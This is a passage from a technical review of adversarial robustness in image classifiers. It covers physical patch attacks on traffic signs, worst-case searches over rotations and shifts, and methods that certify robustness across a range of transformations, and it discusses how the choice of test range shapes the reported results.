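| Right-turn sign with altered arrow, LISA-CNN | 3 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Stop sign, graffiti stickers, LISA-CNN | 1 | 2 | 7 | 67% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers, LISA-CNN | 5 | 3 | 7 | 100% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers, GTSRB-CNN | 4 | 2 | 6 | 80% |

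The graffiti stickers are the best example in this literature of how much the chosen range can matter. Testing only at 5 feet would have given them a success rate of 20 per cent, and testing only from 15 feet outwards would have given 100 per cent. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, in which patches weaken as the camera moves away. The overall rates are also rough, because each position counts for almost 7 percentage points.

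More than half of the laboratory positions are within 10 feet of the sign. A car approaching from 250 feet at 20 miles an hour takes about eight and a half seconds to reach the sign and spends only the last third of a second within 10 feet of it. The laboratory success rate therefore gives most of its weight to a small part of the drive. The road test weights conditions more naturally, because Eykholt and colleagues filmed from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8 per cent of frames against LISA-CNN and 87.5 per cent against GTSRB-CNN, a gap of 2.7 points, compared with 20 points in the laboratory.

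A smaller experiment used a sticker on a coffee mug to make Inception v3 label the mug a cash machine. The test covered seven distances from 8 to 32 inches, each head-on and at 15°. The sticker worked at all eight positions up to 20 inches and failed at four of the six beyond. The reported success rate is 71.4 per cent, but it would have been 100 per cent if the test had stopped at 20 inches.

Cropping hardly varied in these tests. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture by hand before classifying it, so that the sign sat in the frame as it had in the pictures used for the design. When they later cropped more or less at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers' success rate fell to 70 per cent on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave the signs some wrong label in 90 and 100 per cent of cases respectively. In a car, software does the cropping,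 often a detector of the kind that Lu and colleagues had tested. Eykholt and colleagues left detectors out of the study, though they report that an improved version of their method fools detectors too.

Morgulis and colleagues came closer to the original question by attacking the sign-reading system of a production car, whose workings they didn't know. They used EOT to design altered speed-limit signs against their own classifier. They then showed about 1,500 candidates on a television 7 to 15 metres from a camera, at angles up to 45°, and used a second classifier to filter out the weak ones. They printed a small selection of the rest and drove past them on a test track at 30 to 70 kilometres an hour, over several hours of changing daylight. About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and most of those did so on almost every lap. They also counted it as a success if the system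 froze for a minute, which sometimes happened. Because the printed signs were heavily selected, 40 per cent is a poor estimate of how often a typical altered sign would work. But an attacker can also select signs, and a few that work on almost every lap are enough to show that the claim of "no need to worry" was too strong.

### What a wider range costs

Athalye and colleagues name two limits on their method. The first is that a wider distribution of transformations generally needs a larger perturbation. Keeping an image adversarial under rotations of up to 30° takes a smaller change than keeping it adversarial under rotation, shifting and rescaling together.

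A simplified model shows why. Suppose a perturbation d succeeds in view i if gᵢ · d ≥ m, where gᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of the most useful pixel changes for that view and m is how far d must go in that direction to change the label. For a single view, the smallest perturbation that works is m·g₁, with length m. If k views need unrelated changes, so that their vectors are at right angles, the smallest perturbation that works in all of them is m(g₁ + … + gₖ), with length m√k. Nine such views therefore need a perturbation three times as large as one view does. Neighbouring views need similar changes, so widening the range slightly increases the required perturbation by much less than this.

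The published perturbations fit this pattern. The average change per pixel was about a hundred times as large for the simulated 3D objects as for the flat images, although the two experiments differ in more than their ranges. The 3D printer also reproduced colours so poorly that Athalye and colleagues had to design for a wide range of colour errors, and they predict that a more accurate printer would have allowed a fainter perturbation.

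A success rate is hard to interpret unless the size of the perturbation is also reported. Two attacks may each succeed in 90 per cent of views across their own ranges of transformations, even if one is nearly invisible and the other is a conspicuous sticker.

The second limit is that some distributions are too wide for any attack. In the simplified model, if two views require opposite changes, no perturbation can work for both, however large d is. Athalye and colleagues give an extreme example, a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, so no trace of the perturbation reaches the classifier. Less extreme cases are common in physical tests. A flat patch seen edge-on covers almost none of the picture, so including such views limits the average success rate of any flat patch.

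### When the design range and the test range differ

Athalye and colleagues drew their simulated test conditions from the same distributions they had designed for. An attacker who puts a patch on a road sign can't be sure that real conditions will match the design range. In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) measured how well patches work when the design and test ranges differ. They used EOT to design patches against ResNet-50, a standard classifier, over several ranges, and pasted them digitally into test pictures with the correct perspective. They then tested every patch over the same wide range. They varied yaw (turning the patch away from the camera, as when a car passes a sign), roll (turning it within its own plane) and distance, mostly one at a time. They used 15 target labels, sorted in advance into easy, medium and hard. Each cell gives the average success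 rate over the whole test range, first for the narrowest design range and then for the widest.

| Condition | Design ranges compared | Test range | Easy targets | Medium targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 0° only; ±60° | 180° in all | 34% → 52% | 26% → 47% | 6% → 7% |
| Roll | 0° only; ±180° | Full circle | 8% → 81% | 6% → 49% | 1% → 2% |
| Distance | 7 m only; 4 to 10 m | 10 m in all | 31% → 67% | 22% → 57% | 4% → 20% |

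The metres are only labels for sizes in a simulation.

The roll results show the trade-off most clearly. Patches designed for one orientation succeeded almost every time at exactly 0° for easy and medium targets, but their success rate dropped as soon as the patch turned. Medium-target patches designed for the full circle succeeded between 40 and 80 per cent of the time at every orientation. The single-orientation design would therefore rank first if the test kept the patch upright, even though the full-circle design would be about eight times as successful across all orientations.

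*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) reports that patches designed for many rotations work across them but excel at none. Lennon and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later concluded instead that a wider design range generally helps. Both findings can hold, at least for roll, because widening the range lowers the patches' peak performance but raises their average over a wide test range. However, Lennon and colleagues' claim that widening helped in all experiments is slightly overstated. For medium targets, a roll range of ±180° did no better than ±90° (49 against 50 per cent), and for hard targets ±45° did better than either. Yuan and Zhang likewise find that wider EOT ranges help up to a point, after which the gains are inconsistent.

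Success dropped steeply at a yaw of about 60° and was zero by 70° in almost every case, even for patches designed for ±60°. A patch that always worked up to 70° on either side and never beyond would average 78 per cent over the 180° test, so the 52 per cent for easy targets is about two-thirds of the realistic maximum.

Designing for distances of 6 to 8 metres, a ratio of farthest to nearest of 1.33, gave an average of 53 per cent on easy targets, against 67 per cent for 4 to 10 metres. The turtle's design range was narrower still, with a ratio of 1.2, so the turtle would probably lose much of its effect at several times the design distance, but nobody has published that test. The choice of target label made more difference than most of the ranges did. Athalye and colleagues picked their labels at random, which may explain part of the wide spread in their 3D results.

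A design range can also be wide but leave out a transformation that matters. Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, tested ShapeShifter, an EOT attack on detectors that resizes, shifts, rotates and shears its patches but keeps them flat. They showed the patches on a screen in front of three cameras spaced 70 centimetres apart and counted how often all three detectors reported the target label. The rate was 48 per cent for patches with the target "person" and 37 per cent for "car". They then rendered each patch on a virtual billboard turned away from the camera and showed the result on the same screen. The rates fell to 3 and 7 per cent. Because the flat billboard doesn't bend the patch, Răduţoiu and colleagues attribute the drop to the turning alone, which is reasonable as long as the patch stayed about the same size on the screen.

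Their own method renders patches on 3D objects during design, with the camera up to 35° to the side and 20° up or down. It beat ShapeShifter for all four target labels on the billboard, which was one of the objects used in the design. On a T-shirt, which was not, ShapeShifter did better for two of the four labels. The range of surface shapes used in the design therefore also affects the results.

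Recent papers still choose very different ranges. *Vision Transformers* (2025), on patches against a newer type of network, uses rotations of up to 20° and sizes from 25 to 125 per cent, a fivefold span. Ji and colleagues use rotations of up to 15° and sizes from 90 to 110 per cent, a 1.2-fold span, with only four random transformations per step. Neither span covers the twelvefold change in apparent size on an approach from 60 metres to 5. If signs designed over a 1.2-fold span failed at longer distances, the cause could be the narrow design range, blur or both. Testing a second set designed for a wider span would help to separate these causes.

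## Searching a range for the worst case

EOT optimises for the average view, but an attacker who can choose the view may not need a perturbation. The relevant measure is then W(0), the worst-case failure rate on unaltered inputs, and the tester must search for the condition that makes each input fail.

Widening a range T can't lower its worst-case failure rate, W(T). If T lies inside a larger range T′, any input that fails under some condition in T also fails under that condition in T′, so W(T) ≤ W(T′).

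A low worst-case rate over ±30° therefore implies a low worst-case rate over ±15°, but the same does not hold for averages. Adding a nuisance variable also counts as widening the range, as long as the test still includes the variable's previous fixed value.

The proof applies to the whole range, not just the points a tester tries. If someone tests −30°, 0° and 30°, then switches to −40°, 0° and 40° to widen the range, the new test no longer includes −30° and 30°, so the measured rate can fall.

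### Rotations and shifts of ordinary pictures

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied how best to find small rotations and shifts that fool neural networks. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, they rotated pictures about their centres, then shifted them sideways and up or down, without adding an adversarial pattern. They credit Fawzi and Frossard with first noticing, in 2015, that such small movements fool networks. The study was published in December 2017, five months after the first EOT results, and one of its researchers had also helped develop EOT.

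They tested classifiers on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels across), CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of ten kinds of object, 32 pixels across) and ImageNet (scaled to 299 pixels). For all three, the range was up to 30° of rotation either way and shifts of roughly 10 per cent of the picture's size in each direction, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Black pixels filled any space left empty.

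Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of searching this range:

- Grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 in all. The angles are 2° apart.
- Worst-of-k tries k random combinations, here 10.
- Gradient search starts from one random combination and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is.

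The table gives the accuracy that remained after each, for classifiers trained in the standard way.

| Condition | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

For the same CIFAR-10 network, pictures and range, the average failure rate is 39.1 per cent and the worst-case rate is at least 97.2 per cent. Both figures include the 7.4 per cent of pictures that the network got wrong to begin with.

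Training against pixel perturbations like those Kurakin and colleagues used did not reliably protect networks. Under grid search, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 6.0 per cent accuracy, and an MNIST network had only 1.2 per cent, far less than the standard MNIST network.

### The chance that random tries find a failure

Worst-of-10 did most of the damage on CIFAR-10 with about an eightieth of the grid's effort. To see why, let p be the share of conditions under which a given picture fails. One random draw misses the failures with probability 1 − p. All of k independent draws miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so worst-of-k finds a failure with probability

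1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 5 per cent and k = 10 this is 40 per cent.

| Share of conditions that fail (p) | Found by 10 draws | Found by 100 | Found by 775 | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 54% | 2,995 |

If a picture fails at a small fraction p of the settings in a range, it takes about 3/p random draws to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. A worst-of-10 search is therefore good at finding pictures that fail often but poor at finding those that fail rarely.

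If p is the share of the range over which a picture is misclassified, the average failure rate is the mean of p over all pictures, and the worst-case rate is the share of pictures with p above zero, ignoring failures at isolated points. Worst-of-k falls in between, and comparing it with the average roughly indicates how p varies between pictures. If every CIFAR-10 picture failed equally often, p would be 39.1 per cent for each, and accuracy under worst-of-10 would be 0.609^10, or about 0.7 per cent. The reported figure is 20.1 per cent. Assuming that pictures misclassified from the start always fail, and spreading the remaining failures evenly over the rest, raises the prediction only to 1.4 per cent.

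So the failures must be concentrated in some of the pictures. For example, if 58 per cent of pictures each failed in 10 per cent of the conditions and the other 42 per cent each failed in 79 per cent, accuracy would be 61 per cent on a random draw and 20 per cent under worst-of-10. Many other splits would also fit these results. Engstrom and colleagues counted the failing grid points for each picture and describe a similar pattern across their tests. Most pictures failed at few points, but a sizeable minority failed at a fifth or more.

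A grid has an advantage over random draws when only one variable is searched. If the grid angles are 2° apart, any unbroken band of failing angles at least 2° wide contains a grid point. A band exactly 2° wide takes up a thirtieth of the range, and 31 random draws would find it only 65 per cent of the time. The advantage disappears as variables are added, because each one multiplies the number of grid points, while the worst-of-k formula depends only on p and k.

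### Why gradient search fails

Gradient search is the standard tool for finding pixel perturbations, and Engstrom and colleagues expected it to be competitive for finding transformations too. On CIFAR-10 it took 200 steps per picture and left accuracy at 62.7 per cent, which made it no more effective than a single random transformation. The ImageNet result was much the same. On MNIST it was more effective than a single random transformation, but less effective than ten random guesses.

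Plots of the loss against angle and horizontal shift for a few pictures showed many separate peaks, most of them low. Gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. For example, a picture's loss might have several peaks between −30° and 30°, with only the one at 22° high enough to change the label, so that the network errs between 20° and 24°. If the search reaches that peak only when it starts at 15° or above, a random start will succeed a quarter of the time. Ten random guesses would land between 20° and 24° about half the time, for a twentieth of the effort. On MNIST the plots had fewer peaks but also large flat areas, with no slope for the search to follow.

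Pixel attacks seldom get stuck on a minor peak of the loss. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that attacks using rotation and shifts get stuck because they have so few variables. An attacker who can alter thousands of pixels can usually find some change that increases the loss further, but one who can alter only an angle and two shifts can reach a minor peak where no small change does.

Local search without gradients has a similar weakness. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) tried an evolution strategy on MNIST. It makes random changes to the best transformation found so far and keeps any that makes the classifier do worse. With 100 tries per picture, it lowered accuracy to 37.9 per cent, while ten unguided random draws lowered it to 27.2 per cent.

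A weak search can also put classifiers in the wrong order. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, trained three kinds of CIFAR-10 network to resist rotations and shifts, then tested each with both gradient and grid search over Engstrom and colleagues' range. The networks' accuracy was 88.2, 88.8 and 89.9 per cent under the weaker gradient search, but 77.7, 64.3 and 69.7 per cent under grid search. The network that narrowly came last under gradient search was the best by 8 points under grid search. All three had been trained against gradient search, which may have made them especially good at withstanding it, but a developer who tests with the same search used in training would be in the same position.

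### Varying one thing at a time

In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, grid search reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 66.2 per cent with shifts alone, 24.7 per cent with rotations alone and 2.8 per cent with both. By the proof at the start of this section, the combined search cannot give higher accuracy than either search alone, because its grid includes every pure rotation and every pure shift. The proof does not give the size of the drop, which has two causes that are hard to separate: the combined test covers a wider range, and it tries 775 points per picture instead of 31 or 25.

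On MNIST, shifts alone made the network fail on 10.2 per cent of digits, rotations alone on 29.0 per cent, and the combined search on 74.0 per cent. Even if no digit were in both of the first two groups, they would total only 39.2 per cent. So for at least a third of all digits, the network failed only when a rotation and a shift from the grid were combined. A tester who checked one variable at a time, as many physical tests of patches do, would have missed nearly half of the failures.

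Barbany Mayor added shearing of up to 20° and stretching or shrinking by up to 40 per cent along each axis, for six variables in all. For networks trained in the standard way, accuracy under worst-of-10 fell from 27.2 to 0.16 per cent. Failures had become so common in the wider range that ten draws nearly always included one. Extra search effort can't explain this drop, because the number of draws stayed at ten.

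Grid search soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Adding 31 values of shearing and 5 for each of two scales would increase the 775 combinations to about 600,000 per picture. Tests that search over an object's full 3D pose, or over pose and lighting together, have the same problem.

### What fills the corners

Rotating a square picture cuts off its corners and leaves black triangles in their place. The classifiers might have failed because part of the object was gone or because of the triangles, in which case the test would provide little evidence about rotation itself.

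To check whether cropping caused the failures, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that no movement could push any of it out of view, and trained new networks on the padded pictures. Grid search still reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 6.6 per cent. On ImageNet it reduced accuracy to 15.4 per cent, about half of what it had been under grid search without the canvas. They conclude that cropping isn't the reason for the failures.

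That holds for rotations and shifts combined, but less well for shifts alone. Shifts made the CIFAR-10 network fail on 16.6 per cent of pictures with the canvas and 33.8 per cent without it, so lost or blacked-out edges may account for around half of the failures without the canvas. Rotations alone lowered accuracy to 12.4 per cent with the canvas and 24.7 per cent without it. The padded networks were trained separately, so some of these differences may come from the networks themselves.

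In another test they filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random movements with black filling kept 59.9 per cent accuracy under grid search with black filling, but only 40.6 per cent with mirrored edges. A network trained with mirrored edges had the opposite preference. How the software fills the gaps is thus a nuisance variable in its own right, and one that a description such as "rotations of up to 30°" leaves out. (The same comparison gives the standard network 8.1 per cent accuracy with black filling, where the main results give 2.8, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

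### Training on a wider range than the test

One remedy is to train the classifier on rotated and shifted pictures. Engstrom and colleagues tried two versions of this. The first applied a single random transformation to each training picture. The second drew ten and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long. They trained networks by each method on the range used in the test and on a wider one, with rotations of up to 40° and shifts of up to about 13 per cent of the picture's size. They tested every network on the original range.

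| Training | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.9% | 2.8% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random transformations, 30° | 90.9% | 58.9% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Random transformations, 40° | 91.2% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 33.9% |
| Worst of ten, 30° | 92.4% | 69.2% | 73.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst of ten, 40° | 92.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 50.2% |

Training on random transformations raises CIFAR-10 accuracy under a random movement to 90.9 per cent, close to the standard network's 92.6 per cent on unchanged pictures. A developer who measured only this average could reasonably conclude that the problem was solved, but the network still misclassifies 41 per cent of pictures for at least one movement on the grid.

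Widening the training range from 30° to 40° helped a little in most cases, by 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 under grid search. A likely reason is that images rotated by 30° are at the very edge of the narrower range but well inside the wider one. On ImageNet, the wider range made worst-of-ten training, which uses the hardest of ten transformations, slightly less effective. Worst-of-ten training itself helped far more than the extra 10°, adding 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet.

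The wider training range had a larger effect when Engstrom and colleagues also had the classifier vote, taking its most common answer across several randomly moved copies of the incoming picture. Each copy was rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5 per cent of the picture's size. If an attacker has already turned the picture by 30°, the network may then have to classify it at 45°. With voting, the CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations of up to 40° was 81.5 per cent accurate under grid search, against 77.3 per cent for the one trained on rotations of up to 30°.

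### A search only finds some of the failures

These searches can miss failures, but the failures they find are real. The failure rate they find is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case failure rate, and an accuracy such as 2.8 per cent is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. An upper bound on the failure rate requires a proof, called a certificate.

The bound becomes tighter as the search tries more transformations. Barbany Mayor tested an MNIST network trained on the worst of ten transformations, with all six variables allowed to vary. Its accuracy was 75.9 per cent under worst-of-10 and 39.6 per cent under worst-of-100, with the same range in both tests. If every picture had been equally likely to fail, the second figure would have been about 6 per cent, so here too some pictures were more likely to fail than others. There is no sign that 100 guesses per picture found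 all the failures.

For three variables and small pictures, 775 points seem to be nearly enough. Yang and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a grid of 7,500 points over the same range, with 10 values for each shift and 75 for the angle. Accuracy fell by a further 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less than 1 on street-number photographs. This comparison slightly understates what a larger search can find, because ten evenly spaced shifts skip the unshifted position, so the finer grid doesn't contain the coarser one. Pooling the two could only have raised the failure rate.

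The spacing of the points can matter more than the width of the range. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested vision transformers on two grids of shifts. One had whole-pixel steps up to 6 pixels in each direction, and the other had half-pixel steps up to 3 pixels, so both had 169 points. The shifts were cyclic, meaning that whatever left the picture on one side reappeared on the other. One of the networks had a component that makes its answer unaffected by whole-pixel cyclic shifts. It kept its full 81.3 per cent accuracy on the whole-pixel grid, but only 78.2 per cent on the half-pixel grid. A tester who used only whole pixels would have missed this 3.1-point loss and reported a worst-case loss of zero. An ordinary network of the same size did slightly worse on the wider grid, with 70.9 per cent, than on the finer one, with 71.3 per cent.

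A worst-case result should therefore be reported with both the range and the search method. Worst-case accuracy also differs a good deal between networks tested with the same range and search. Barbany Mayor's standard MNIST network was almost as accurate on unchanged digits as Engstrom and colleagues' (99.1 against 99.3 per cent), but under a near-identical grid search its accuracy fell to zero, while theirs fell to 26 per cent.

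### Current models

Engstrom and colleagues tested old networks trained on far less data than is now usual. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) ran a similar test on stronger models, including DINOv2, trained on unlabelled pictures, and open-CLIP, trained on two billion captioned pictures. They avoided empty edges by cutting a 224-pixel square out of a 256-pixel picture and moving the square. As when a camera turns very slightly, a strip of the scene leaves on one side and a new strip enters on the other. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the object stays in view wherever the square moves.

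A model fails this test on a picture if its predicted label changes when the picture moves, whether or not the original prediction was right. The table gives the share of pictures on which each model fails, first for a random shift and then for the worst one. ConvNeXt-L is a large modern convolutional network, and AFC is a network designed to be immune to cyclic shifts.

| Model | Random, up to 1 pixel | Random, up to 9 pixels | Worst, up to 1 pixel | Worst, up to 9 pixels |
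|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 8.4% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| open-CLIP | 5.6% | 9.5% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 12.3% |

The best models still have this problem, but in a milder form. DINOv2 changes its label for about one picture in six when an attacker can pick any shift of up to 9 pixels, which is 4 per cent of the picture's width. A random shift over the same range changes the label for one in 24. Widening the range from 1 pixel to 9 multiplies DINOv2's average rate of label changes by 1.7 and its worst-case rate by 2.4. Training on a lot of data evidently does not solve the problem, since open-CLIP, which was trained that way, does slightly worse than ResNet-50, a design from 2015.

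All the models fail much more often under a stricter definition of failure. Many systems use the list of numbers that a model computes from a picture rather than its final label. Shifman and Weiss used those numbers to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and counted a failure if shifting the original picture changed the match. For DINOv2, the match changed under at least one single-pixel shift for 38 per cent of pictures, and under at least one shift of up to 9 pixels for 73 per cent.

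These results also cast doubt on the 2017 figure for ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues tested five shift values spaced 12 pixels apart, covering 24 pixels either way. If moving a picture by one pixel can change the answer, a grid that coarse probably missed many failures, and the true worst-case accuracy was probably well below 31.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues checked a finer grid, but only on small pictures, where the original shifts were 1.5 pixels apart.

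Changing the network's design helps. Michaeli and Soudry's vision transformer filters out the fine detail that makes ordinary networks sensitive to exact pixel positions. On the whole-pixel grid, its accuracy fell from 81.8 to 81.3 per cent, while the network it was based on fell from 82.0 to 70.9. Training it took 487 hours instead of 69. However, cyclic shifts make such designs look more robust than they are, because real cameras don't wrap the scene around. AFC, which is built on the same principle, still changes its label for 12.3 per cent of pictures under realistic shifts of up to 9 pixels. Michaeli and Soudry's network also lost accuracy under realistic shifts, although less than the others they tested.

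The recent evidence on rotation comes from vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that rotation changed the answers of two such models more often than any other natural change it tested, including shifts and changes of scale. The 8-billion-parameter model was no steadier than the 2-billion-parameter one, and its answers flipped more often under several kinds of change. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) uses Engstrom and colleagues' limit of 30° but tests only the two end points, −30° and 30°, on a canvas enlarged so that nothing is cut off. In the 2017 plots, the angles that fooled a classifier were scattered in separate bands across the range, so searching the angles in between would very likely find more pictures on which these models change their answers.

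## Proofs that cover a whole range

A certificate is a proof that no condition within a stated range changes the system's answer on a given input, including conditions that a search would skip. If the system's original answer is correct, the certificate proves that F(0, t) = 0 for every t in T. For example, a certificate for one picture of a stop sign and rotations of up to 30° either way covers every angle in that range, including 17.3°. It doesn't cover 31°, where the classifier may be right or wrong.

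Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the system classifies correctly and that have a certificate. To obtain certificates for rotation and lighting, researchers mainly either split the range into small intervals and bound the network's output on each, or build a new classifier that votes over randomly altered copies of the picture.

### Splitting the range and bounding every pixel

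Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a system called DeepG, which certifies a picture against rotation as follows:

1. Divide the range of angles into short intervals, such as 0° to 1°.
2. For each pixel, calculate its brightness at a few angles in the interval. Fit one straight line just below these values and another just above them.
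3. Work out how far the brightness could cross either line between the sampled angles, and move the lines apart by that much.
4. Pass the lines to a verifier, a program that traces them through the network and calculates the lowest and highest score each label could get.
5. Pass the interval if the correct label's lowest score beats every other label's highest score. Certify the picture if every interval passes.

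Step 3 turns a fit to a few samples into a proof. Let r be the gap between the pixel's brightness and the lower line at the middle of a stretch w degrees wide. If the gap changes by at most L per degree, it is at least r − Lw/2 everywhere in the stretch.

Balunović and colleagues track the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, as a handwritten digit rotates from 0° to 45°. Across five sampled angles, the brightness falls from 0.98 to 0.44. The best straight line below these samples is 1.07 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle in radians. At 45° the line is at 0.36 but the pixel's brightness is about 0.30, so the line isn't a true lower bound. DeepG calculates that the line is never more than 0.10 too high and lowers it by that amount, to 0.97 − 0.9φ.

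The final pairs of lines enclose every picture that a rotation in the interval can produce. They also enclose many pictures that no rotation can produce, because the verifier lets each pixel lie anywhere between its two lines. The proof fails if the network would misclassify any of these impossible pictures, so a failed proof does not show that the network misclassifies a real rotation.

With shorter intervals, the proof has to cover fewer impossible pictures. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) rewrote DeepG's calculations to run on graphics processors and reran its tests on the original networks. One of these networks classified 98 of 100 MNIST digits correctly. For rotations of up to 30° either way, the new version certified 86 of those digits with 6° intervals and all 98 with 1° intervals. The proof with 1° intervals took 0.4 seconds per digit, compared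 with 211 seconds for the original DeepG.

### Why rotation is harder than brightness

Changing the brightness and contrast of a picture turns each pixel p into αp + β, where α multiplies the brightness and β adds to it. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses this formula for systems that steer by camera. The formula is already linear in α and β, so there is no curve to bound and steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary.

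Rotation is harder because the rotated picture's pixels don't line up with the original's. For each new pixel, the software finds the point it came from, which usually lies between four original pixels, and uses bilinear interpolation to average the four, giving more weight to the nearer ones. As the angle changes, the source point moves along an arc and the new pixel's brightness follows a curve, which can have a kink wherever the point crosses into a different group of four.

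*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) follows these curves more closely by using several joined line segments for each bound. With 6° intervals, this method certified 91 digits, compared with 86 of the same set for Cohen and colleagues' single lines. But it was about 25 times slower, and single lines with 1° intervals did even better.

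Proofs based on voting also have to allow for the blur that interpolation causes. If you rotate a picture by 10° and then back, you get a slightly blurred version, because the software has averaged neighbouring pixels twice. Doubling a picture's brightness and then halving it, by contrast, restores the original as long as no pixel went past white.

### A vote over random copies

Randomised smoothing replaces the original classifier with a vote. Researchers first used it against small changes to pixel values, and Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended it to rotations and shifts. For rotation, the basic method has four steps:

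1. Draw random angles from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation σ.
2. Rotate the incoming picture by each angle, classify every copy and output the most common label.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p_A on the winning label's true share of the vote and an upper limit p_B on the runner-up's.
4. Calculate the guaranteed range, r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

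Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the vote into a number of standard deviations, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. If σ is 30°, the winner has at least 84 per cent of the vote and the runner-up has at most 16 per cent, the guaranteed range is about 30° either way.

The proof works because turning the picture by γ before the vote only shifts the bell curve of random angles by γ. If γ is small compared with σ, the old and new curves largely overlap, so most of the votes can't change. In the worst case, the winner's share falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − γ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 30°, a share of 84 per cent falls to 50 per cent when γ reaches 30°.

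The number of votes also limits the range. If 50 copies all get the same label, a tester can be 99 per cent confident only that the label's true share is at least 91 per cent. With σ = 30°, that guarantees at most 41°. If 200 copies all got the same label, the guarantee would rise to 60°.

The argument assumes that turning a picture by γ and then by another angle gives the same result as turning it once by the sum, which is only approximately true because of interpolation. Fischer and colleagues calculate a limit on the difference between a picture rotated twice and one rotated once. They make each vote insensitive to differences of that size by adding random pixel noise to many copies of each rotated picture and taking a second vote among those copies. On MNIST they used 200 rotations with 10,000 noisy copies of each, or 2 million classifications for a single digit.

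The table gives their certified accuracy for rotation, using networks trained on rotated and noisy pictures. The 0° column gives the voting classifier's certified accuracy when an attacker applies no rotation. Restricted ImageNet is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Original network, unrotated | 0° | ±10° | ±20° | ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 89% | 88% | 87% | 85% |
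| CIFAR-10 | 56% | 32% | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 78% | 74% | 72% | 68% | 61% |
| ImageNet | 38% | 23% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

Widening the rotation range from 10° to 30° lowers certified accuracy by 3 percentage points on MNIST and by more than half on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, most of the loss occurs before any rotation. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives a general reason for such losses, which is that ordinary networks perform poorly under the noise that smoothing adds.

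The two ImageNet rows are weaker than full proofs. Calculating the interpolation limit over every angle was too slow for large pictures, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest difference found at ten random angles. They acknowledge that the guarantee then formally holds only against attackers who choose angles at random. They also had to choose how many pictures the limit should cover, and this choice changed the result for the same range of angles. At ±30°, certified accuracy was 12 per cent with a limit that held for an estimated 75 per cent of ImageNet pictures, and 6 per cent with one that held for 99 per cent.

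In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) covered the angles between samples by proving a limit on how much a picture can change from one sampled angle to the next. They certified 30.4 per cent of ImageNet pictures for rotations of up to 30° either way. They need no such limit for brightness, contrast or blur, because applying one of these twice is equivalent to applying it once at a different setting. Although brightness changes are easy to reason about, random changes of up to 40 per cent cut a standard ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4 to 21.8 per cent.

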